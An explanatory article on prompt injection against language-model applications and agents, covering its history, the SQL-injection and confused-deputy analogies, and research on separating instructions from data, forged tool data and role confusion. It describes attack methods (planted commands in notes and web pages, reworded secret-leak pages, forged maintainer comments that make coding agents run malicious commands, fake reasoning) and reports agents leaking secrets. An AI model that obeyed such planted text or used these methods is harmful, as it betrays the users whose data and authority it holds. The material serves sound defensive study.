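# Prompt injection: why crafted text can make language models leak data and disrupt systems

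## How a language model reads instructions and data

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker writes text and puts it where the model will process it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The text can be plain English in an email, a web page, a shared document or a chat box, and the attacker doesn't need the model's code or the victim's password. The harm depends on what the software can do. A hijacked translation program prints nonsense, while an assistant with access to a mailbox may forward private mail to a stranger.

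### One sequence of text

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written $p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$. The surrounding software picks one of them, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this step many times to produce a long answer. The tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ are called the context, and the probabilities depend only on the context and on what training has fixed in the model.

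A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it gets. It may well follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples in which a helpful response follows a request, until carrying out a request becomes the likely way to continue it. The tuned model still predicts the next token, and it has no separate input channel for commands.

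Applications combine text from several parties, so they label each stretch of it with a role tag, which marks the text as coming from the system (in practice the developer), the user, the model or a tool. The tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model learns during training to treat text differently depending on its tag, and nothing outside the model enforces this difference.

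An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and read their results. InfoQ (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for software to act. The agent program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, possibly enough to exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once. Any of the tool results may contain text written by someone the user doesn't know.

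Suppose a user asks an office assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting". The assistant has tools for opening files and sending email. It needs the meeting notes to find out which document Bob wanted and what his email address is. An outsider can edit those notes, perhaps because they once received an editing link. After the assistant opens the notes, its context reads as follows.

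| Order | Text in the sequence | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions for an office assistant, with descriptions of the file and email tools | The developer |
| 2 | The request to send Bob his document | The user |
| 3 | A tool call that opens the meeting notes | The model |
| 4 | The notes: who attended, Bob's address, the name of the document, and anything added since | Anyone with editing rights, including the outsider |

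A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, separated only by role tags, and predicts what follows the last token. If an outsider has added a sentence telling the assistant to send the user's document to another address, that sentence is closer to the end of the sequence than the user's request is.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, put the situation into a formula when they tested Google's Gemini models:

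$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv}))$$

Here $M$ is the model, $y$ is its output, $x_{user}$ is the user's request, $d_{priv}$ is private data in the context, and $x_{adv}$ is the attacker's text. The attack succeeds when $y$ contains a correctly formed tool call that sends $d_{priv}$ to the attacker. The attacker controls only $x_{adv}$ and must write it without seeing the private data. They might guess the kind of request the user will make, though, since many people ask for summaries of their unread mail.

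The outsider could also, less conspicuously, replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. Because that edit contains no instruction, it is false data rather than prompt injection in the strict sense, but the document still goes to the outsider.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack on the meeting notes is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material that the model reads while it works, and the user is the victim. In a direct prompt injection, which researchers found first, the attacker types the text into the application's own input.

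In the spring of 2022, Preamble, a small AI security company, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would follow an instruction hidden in the material it was supposed to classify. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company reported this to OpenAI on 3 May, received confirmation of receipt within half an hour, and kept the matter private until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also says that Preamble's Jon Cefalu reported the problem privately in May and that someone else published it in September.

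On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a series of examples on Twitter in which he told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text itself told the model to output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison (2022) popularized it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He also pointed out there that the attack exposed a security hole, because companies were already building products by adding customers' text to a prewritten prompt. Within days, strangers used the attack on one such product, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. They got it to repeat its own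 instructions and threaten the US president.

Preamble's staff also published a paper that month with a researcher at Tufts University, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 40 prompts that combined a classification task with an instruction to disregard the task and give an unrelated label. For GPT-3 they show a single case, in which the planted label beat the correct one by a margin of nearly 14%. They also tested three older models that fill in a blanked-out word, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and report that the injection worked at rates of 42.5%, 67.5% and 67.5%. None of the three had any instruction tuning, so the injection probably worked because a word that appears in the context becomes a more probable answer, rather than because the models followed an order. If so, text in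 the context can steer a prediction even when the model isn't following instructions.

All of this assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) argued that once an application fetches documents on its own, anyone who can get text into those documents can reach the model without touching the application. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. When the Edge browser's chat sidebar was open, text on a web page affected the model even though it was invisible to the human visitor. They also listed other routes: an email to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, a comment in a code library, and a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat.

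A role tag records the channel through which text arrived, which often, but not always, indicates who wrote it. When a user pastes a third party's text into a message, for example, that text carries the user's tag.

Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complains in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse, say, to explain how to make a weapon. This requires neither a developer's prompt nor a third party. Prompt injection, as Willison defines it, requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. Untrusted text is text that someone other than the developer or user could have written or, in the direct case, text from a user whom the developer has no reason to trust. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus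 Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definition, but not everyone uses the terms this way. Shi and colleagues count jailbreaks as one type of direct prompt injection, so in their scheme only indirect prompt injection is fully separate from jailbreaking.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but forwarding a document by email is an everyday request. In the meeting-notes case, it is harmful because of who asked for it. Shi and colleagues observe that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected commands, because the commands look legitimate.

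### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that goes back to the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A website that looks up a customer by name might build its command by joining three strings: a fixed opening, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. For a visitor who types "susan", the database receives this:

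`select * from users where username = 'susan'`

The database parses the line by treating the words outside the quotation marks as the command and the word inside them as a value to compare. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark. The parser treats that mark as the end of the value and the rest of the attacker's text as further commands, which might delete the whole table.

A parameterised query puts an end to this by changing the order of events. The program first sends the command with an empty slot:

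`select * from users where username = ?`

The database first parses the lookup command with one value missing, which fixes what the command is. The program then sends the visitor's text, and the database binds it to the empty slot without changing the command. A quotation mark in the text is treated as part of the username, so the lookup finds nobody. Binding doesn't protect against false values. A visitor who types another customer's name still gets that customer's record unless some other check stops them. The outsider who swaps Bob's address is exploiting the same gap.

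Willison first thought that language models needed an interface with separate fields for instructions and data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. Goodside tried the older remedy of quoting, putting the text to be translated in quotation marks as a formatted string. Brian Mastenbrook got around it with text that imitated the format, supplying a finished translation and then a "next" one with new directions. A database parser's rules prevent an escaped quotation mark from ending a string, but in a prompt a quotation mark is only evidence of where the string ends, and an attacker can supply contrary evidence. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, admitted to having "no idea how to reliably beat" it. By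 April 2023 Willison had added a note to the original post saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

Unlike the database, which fixes the command before the data arrives, a language model has no separate parsing stage. It computes each new token from the entire context, so the meeting notes are as much a part of the computation as the developer's instructions.

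The telephone network once had a similar defect. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalls that in the 1960s anyone could call for free by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this class of attacks ended only when a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that the same fix will work for language models soon, because data is supposed to affect what they do. A username should never alter a database lookup, but the assistant in the meeting notes example has to use the notes to decide which file to open and where to send it. Strictly separating the notes from the assistant's actions would stop the attack but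 also prevent the assistant from doing what the user asked.

### The confusable deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, regards the comparison with SQL injection as dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the word "injection" leads security engineers to expect a fix like parameterised queries, and there may never be one. A model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Marking the data, training the model to prefer real instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add one. David C proposes the confused deputy, a different type of flaw, as a better comparison.

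That term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's system had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

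Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the home directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list would have to be updated for each new one. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, which helped until some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Users could give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but not for the billing records, because they wouldn't have one.

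The assistant in the meeting-notes example is a deputy in this sense because it has the user's authority to open files and send mail. The outsider only has the right to edit a page of notes, but can use the assistant's authority by injecting a sentence into that page.

Prompt injection does not exactly match Hardy's example. His compiler could identify the user's request and lacked only a means of attaching the right authority to it, which engineers could supply. A language model can fail a step earlier, by misidentifying whose request it is handling. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a cure. They should assume that whoever controls the text may in effect control the tools, and where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong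 choice. Capabilities would still limit a confused model, since an assistant with permission to write only to Bob cannot write to anyone else. David C also worries about timing, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and developers are now building language models into most applications.

The next-token argument shows that the design guarantees no boundary between instructions and data, but it doesn't show how often a given model will confuse them. Training pushes models, imperfectly, to treat text under a tool's tag differently from text under a user's tag, and researchers whom Willison quotes call the remaining error "role confusion". In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan at one point call the problem unsolvable. In the next paragraph they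 make the more defensible claim that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in the way these models work and how much comes from the way developers train them.

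## Why a model obeys a command found in its data

A language model follows a planted command for much the same reason that it follows its user's request. In the text it learned from, requests are often followed immediately by what was requested. For example, a forum question gets a reply, and a textbook exercise has a worked solution below it. Instruction tuning strengthens this tendency, and the request can appear almost anywhere in a tuning example, such as after a long document that the user has pasted.

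In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) attribute the missing boundary partly to this training. They show the result in a case with no attacker. They set up Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email announced a team-building event and asked the recipient to confirm receipt. The model called the email tool to send the confirmation.

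Researchers have also found parts of these models that continue patterns. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and an attention head is a single unit that performs it. During ordinary training, some heads become induction heads, which make token B more probable after token A if B followed A earlier in the context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how two layers of attention produce this. In the first layer, the position that holds B receives information about the preceding A. In the second layer, the later A attends to that position, and the model predicts B.

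Copying a sequence is very different from obeying a new command, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads also help large models pick up tasks from context in general. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) summarises the early evidence, which came from models with one to three layers. The heads appeared at the point in training when the models got better at using their context, and removing the heads made them worse at it. The 2025 paper also compares induction heads with a rival explanation, heads that carry a compact representation of the task. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, blocking the copying pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance on pattern tasks about as much as removing those heads entirely.

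None of these experiments involved prompt injection, so induction heads are only a plausible part of the explanation. They would fit Brian Mastenbrook's trick with the "next" translation, though, because GPT-3 was continuing a series.

### What the probability leaves out

Write the developer's text as $s$, the user's request as $u$ and the retrieved data as $d$. The model's output $y$ then has the probability

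$$p(y \mid s, u, d)$$

The model receives the three parts as one sequence, even though the formula writes them as separate letters, and nothing in that sequence records who wrote which words. A role tag is one clue to a passage's authority, along with the passage's tone, position and subject.

A toy formula shows why this helps an attacker. Suppose several requests in the context compete, and the model in effect guesses which one is live:

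$$p(y \mid s, u, d) = \sum_k w_k(s, u, d)\; p(y \mid \text{request } k \text{ is live},\, s, u, d)$$

The weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, are an illustration, and nobody has found such weights stored in a network. In the meeting-notes case, suppose the user's request to send Bob his document has a weight of 0.95 and the outsider's planted request has a weight of 0.05. If the assistant always does what the live request asks, about one run in twenty sends the document to the outsider. But each weight depends on the whole context, and the outsider wrote part of $d$, so they can raise the planted request's weight by rewording it to look more like something the user wants. A parameterised database query in effect fixes these weights at 1 and 0 before the visitor's text arrives.

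### Scoring the separation

Zverev and colleagues, who first posted their paper in March 2024, wanted a number for how far a model tells instructions from data. They treat the model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and move a short command, the probe $x$, from one to the other:

$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D\big(g(s,\, x + d),\; g(s + x,\, d)\big)\big]$$

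Here $s$ is the task, $d$ is the data, $D$ measures the difference between two output distributions, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score 0, because the probe's position would not affect its output.

Nobody can compute this directly because the set of possible outputs is far too large. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear by chance. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a dull product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. Of the probes the model obeyed in the instruction position, the practical score is the share it did not also obey in the data position.

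Suppose a model obeys 80 of 100 probes when they appear in its instructions, and 30 of those 80 when they appear in the data. Its score is $(80 - 30)/80 = 50/80$, or 62.5%. The calculation excludes the 20 probes it failed to obey even as instructions. The researchers report the 80% separately as "utility", because a weak model can get a good score from the few probes it manages to obey.

They tested nine models, the newest from spring 2024, on 9,160 such examples, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2% before the researchers tried to raise them with better prompts and further training.

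| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, best prompt | Separation, further training | Utility, untreated | Utility, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

Without mitigation, Gemma-2B scored best at separating instructions from data, but it answered barely a third of the probes when it was supposed to. Within each model family, the more capable model usually separated the two worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while GPT-4 could classify the paragraph and then answer the crow question. The toy formula would need an extra term to cover cases where the model acts on both requests. The researchers conjecture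 that larger models and more training data won't solve the problem.

GPT-4's jump to 95.3% is the hardest result to reconcile with that view. Most of the gain came from a prompt that marked the data and told the model never to obey it. The researchers caution that GPT-4 helped write the dataset, which may have given it an advantage, and that it still obeyed hundreds of planted probes. The untreated scores are probably too harsh, because developers train chat models to do what the user's message asks. A model that answers a question in that message isn't clearly making a mistake.

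Newer models still answer nearly every extra question placed in their data unless they have been trained not to. On the same data, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives attack success rates of 98.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 96.2% for Llama-4-Scout before any defensive training. These figures count successful attacks, so they aren't separation scores. On AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, the same two models had attack success rates of only 26.7% and 4.9%. A harmless extra question is easy to answer, while the context probably gives a model more reason to reject an order to carry out a stranger's bank transfer.

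### Which instruction wins

The separation score does not measure whether a model ranks instructions by their source. Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and tool results carry no authority. Some train models to do this, and a later section covers their methods.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the system message over the user's, using conflicting constraints that a program could check. For example, the system message might demand at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one such constraint, the six models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the share of responses that satisfied only the system's constraint averaged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The models' default tendencies explained part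 of this. When neither constraint had priority, every model leaned towards lowercase over capitals and towards more than ten sentences over fewer than five.

Obedience improved a lot when the researchers numbered the constraints and stated which one should take priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20.3% to 76.8% with this guidance in the system message, and to 77.7% with it in the user's message. The content of the guidance evidently mattered more than whether it was tagged as system or user text. The test is only indirect evidence about security, because a model does no harm by writing the short blog post its user wanted.

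Training can make a model look better at ranking instructions by source without teaching it to use the tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, gave GPT-3.5 system prompts that said when to refuse, followed by user requests that should trigger a refusal. They then added an order to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt. A model that ranked instructions by source would refuse when the order came from the user and often comply when it came from the system prompt, since the developer had lifted the rule. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the order was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After training on instruction-hierarchy data, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The trained model seems to have learned to respond to the wording of the order, regardless of who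 gave it.

The same researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either data or a request. The model's success rate against one kind of attack rose from 10% to 90%. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain types of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions regardless of which message contained them. After adding swapped examples to the training data, the researchers found that the model had also learned to give special weight to text near the very start of the context. Putting a few bland sentences before the developer's main instruction cut its accuracy on one attack from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

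Models released since then follow the ranks better, though some do so far more reliably than others. For *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models upheld the system's instruction against the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task against text in a tool result 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in the tool results, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. A model can therefore score perfectly on a fixed set of tests even though its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will follow the ranks.

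The kind of command mattered too. Models resisted planted commands to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but commands to change the answer's format or language only 49.8% of the time. An explicit warning about tool results helped some models much more than others. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of the planted instructions. With a detailed warning, Grok 4.20 resisted 88.9% and Nova 2 Lite 35.2%.

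### The same leak in different words

If a model treats a passage as a command partly because of its wording, then rewording an attack should affect whether it succeeds, even when it asks for the same action. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) tested this on an agent that had to summarise a web page. The agent's context held a fake secret and a rule that the secret could go only to one trusted address. Its tools recorded what it tried to send without sending anything. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading a poisoned page but not after reading a clean one.

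GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten kinds of openly worded attack, including direct orders, hidden text and urgent appeals from a supposed IT department. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the page so that the secret appeared to be a routine part of the job. One version presented it as a check code to attach to the summary, and another as a configuration value. GPT-4o leaked the secret in every trial of both, and in the check-code version it added the secret to its summary without comment. The attack success rate was 40% across all eight versions in this group, one of which was a plain baseline.

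Success depended so much on wording that any single rate is hard to interpret. Five paraphrases of the check-code page succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new pretext that worked was much harder. Thirteen pages with new pretexts failed in all 130 trials.

Rahman and Kim tested whether the agent had recognised the request as a breach of confidentiality and been persuaded by the clever wording. They deleted the confidentiality rule and found that the openly worded attacks still succeeded 0% of the time, so the rule can't have been what stopped them. The reworded attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time without the rule and 31.9% with it. Two runs of an identical set-up had differed by more than that, about 8 points, so the rule had almost no effect. Rahman and Kim conclude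 that the model ignored the open attacks because they read as somebody else's orders, and followed the reworded ones because they read as part of its task. They describe this as confusion between instructions and data.

Two of their other results complicate that conclusion. Under a stricter rule that listed acts such as signing or appending and forbade sending the secret "in any form", the agent leaked nothing in 120 trials. When the rule kept the list but dropped "in any form", 48.8% of attacks succeeded. So the model could apply a rule to the disguised request if the rule plainly covered it. The agent also never leaked the secret when the attacker's page called it a credential, even in a template that otherwise worked every time. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-3.5, where the trained response depended on familiar wording and hardly at all on the source.

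The experiment is limited because the agent made only one decision per trial, GPT-4o is an old model, and each rate applies only to the pages the researchers wrote. Rewording raised the leak rate well above the baseline in five of the six models they tried, but barely changed it in Mistral 7B. The ChatGPT product, as opposed to the bare GPT-4o model, leaked the secret in none of its 48 valid trials, but Rahman and Kim could not determine why from outside.

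### Forged data without a command

An attack can succeed even if the model never mistakes data for an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the agent still follows its user's request but relies on facts the attacker has forged.

Tool results mix data of different standing. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender can write anything in the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind trusted data, $D_T$, and the second untrusted data, $D_U$. With $I$ for the instructions and $a$ for the attacker's text, an ordinary injected command works when

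$$M(I,\, D_T,\, D_U + a) \approx M(I + a,\, D_T,\, D_U)$$

That is, the model $M$ behaves as if the attacker's text were among its instructions. Agent data injection works when

$$M(I,\, D_T,\, D_U + a) \approx M(I,\, D_T + a,\, D_U)$$

The model now behaves as if the mail service had supplied the attacker's text. The separation score compares the two sides of the upper formula, so a model could score 100% and still be vulnerable to this attack.

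The attacker imitates the format of the record. An email's body might contain what looks like the end of that email and the start of another, from a colleague the user trusts. The imitation can work on a language model even if it is too clumsy to get past a database parser, because the model processes text by what it resembles. On records in JSON, a common data format, forgeries with correctly escaped quotation marks worked against GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of attempts, and forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked in 38.8%. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON records and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web page elements. Forging only loose fields instead of a complete record was less effective, succeeding at most 20% of the time.

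Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger has posted a comment there that contains a forged second comment, apparently from the maintainer, presenting a malicious command as the fix. When the researchers tested this, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the forgery. The agent runs the command because it mistakes it for the maintainer's fix, which the user asked it to apply. By default these agents ask the user for approval first, but the explanation they display is based on the same mistake. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

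Choi and colleagues also compared the two attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo. Injected commands succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, and forged data in 49.1% of 108. The 935 commands came with the test suite, which dates from 2024. They were static, meaning they were written before anyone knew the defence, so the 0.2% rate is weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed. Even so, the gap suggests that developers have trained this model to ignore stray commands without making it much better at identifying where data came from.

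Whether this counts as prompt injection depends partly on the definition. Choi and colleagues classify it as a form of indirect prompt injection, although the attacker gives the model no instruction of their own. The outsider who swapped Bob's address in the meeting notes changed a fact in a document they were allowed to edit, whereas this attacker also forges the evidence of who supplied the fact.

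### Dividing the text or steering the output

The newsletter post *Prompt injection is not about segmentation* disputes the assumption, made so far in this section, that the model fails to tell instructions from data. The writer asked a model to check the grammar of a message that contained a request for a pirate joke, and the model told the joke. The writer then showed a model the whole input and asked which part was the user's instruction and which part was the data, and it answered correctly. On this view, the model can separate the two, and the difficulty is steering, or getting the output to follow the right part.

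Larger experiments support the post. Rahman and Kim showed GPT-4o mini their poisoned pages and asked only whether each page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. The model flagged all 80 pages it saw from the reworded group and no clean pages, though as an agent it had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange of ordinary chat came in between, but never when there were eight. The model almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether the messages conflicted, however long the chat.

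They also read the models' written reasoning, which is useful but incomplete evidence of how the models reached their answers. In long conversations, Qwen3.6-35B often overlooked the system's instruction. In short ones, it more often noticed both instructions but ranked them wrongly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in conflicts over safety rules, its reasoning had usually reached the right decision, but its answer didn't follow that decision. In one test, a clear failure of steering, a model noted that it must not reveal an access code and then revealed it while paraphrasing its instructions.

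But asking a model whether a text contains an injection helps it spot one, because the question tells it what to look for and gives it nothing else to do. Rahman and Kim themselves treat their detector's perfect score as an upper bound. Forged data is a harder case for the newsletter's argument. In some of their tests, Choi and colleagues asked the model only for a fact about the record, such as who wrote the first comment. The model had no rival command to resist, but it still returned the attacker's answer in a large share of cases because it had divided the text in the wrong place. Both faults are real, and fixing one would leave the other. Experiments on the network's internal activity, which the next section covers, can examine them more directly than questions put to the model.

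Even a perfect division between instructions and data could not be permanent, because the same text can be either, depending on what the user asks for. Kariyappa and Suh imagine an email from an outsider who asks when a company's next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the question is data to report. If the user has asked the assistant to answer new mail, the question becomes a request to act on, though in their example a developer's rule against sharing project details forbids the obvious reply. A label attached to the email on arrival therefore could not settle how the assistant should treat it.

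## What happens inside the network when sources are confused

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The next layer works from these hidden states and has no other access to the original text. If a network distinguishes the user's words from those of a web page, their hidden states must differ in a way that reflects the source.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for that mark in four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They found that text written the way users write has nearly the same mark whether it is inside a user tag or a tool tag. They call this role confusion and propose it as the mechanism behind prompt injection.

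### Isolating the effect of a tag

Their instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates one property from a hidden state. For the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the probe gives each role $r$ a probability:

$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{\ell,r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}$$

The roles are system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and the model's answer. Training the probe sets its parameters $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Because the probe only adds up weighted numbers, it can find a role only where the network already represents that role as a direction in the space of hidden states.

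Ye and colleagues trained their probe on passages from web crawls, such as a notice for a barbecue class, and wrapped each passage in every role's tags in turn. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could tell the copies apart only by the tag's effect on the hidden states. They also padded the copies so that the probe couldn't use position, and left out the tag tokens themselves. A probe trained on real conversations would be harder to interpret, because text under a user tag usually consists of questions and requests, and the probe might simply learn to spot questions.

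They then ran the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning tokens scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role, while the user's text scored 3% and the answers 5%. With all the tags removed, the reasoning text still scored 83%. When the whole conversation was inside user tags, the reasoning text scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so writing that sounds like reasoning must shift the hidden states in the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and by more than a user tag can offset.

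An injected command in a web page is typically text that sounds like a user but appears under a tool's tag. To imitate this, the researchers took 200 conversations and measured the user's messages first under user tags and then under tool tags.

| Model | User-likeness under user tags | User-likeness under tool tags | Tool-likeness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
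| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the tags governed these scores, user-likeness would fall to nearly zero under a tool tag. It fell by 3 to 12 points.

Position has a similar effect on system text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% for the system role, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into the context scored about 5%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that putting a few bland sentences before the developer's instruction could weaken that instruction.

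The probe has to divide 100% among the roles it knows, so its percentages can't show that a token has no role. A low tool score also doesn't prove that the tag has left no trace, because a different probe might find the tag elsewhere in the hidden state. The measurements support the claim that wording counts for more than the tags do along the directions the tags use. This is narrower than the claim by Ye and colleagues that the boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning the space of hidden states.

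The four models have about 20 to 120 billion parameters, and outsiders can't probe the largest commercial models. In a plain-language write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested clearly separated user text from answers, but fewer had a distinct direction for reasoning.

### From confusion to obedience

Role confusion matters for security only if it changes what models do. A reasoning model normally acts on conclusions it has already written, so text it mistakes for its own reasoning might influence it even more than text it mistakes for the user's. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding imitation reasoning to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of such requests then complied with about 60% on average. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When another model reworded the same arguments in ordinary prose,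 the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored 79% for reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions.

These were jailbreaks, since the user was the attacker. The researchers also hid imitation reasoning in web pages, next to a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attacks on most of the models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the imitation reasoning, it succeeded in 56% to 70%.

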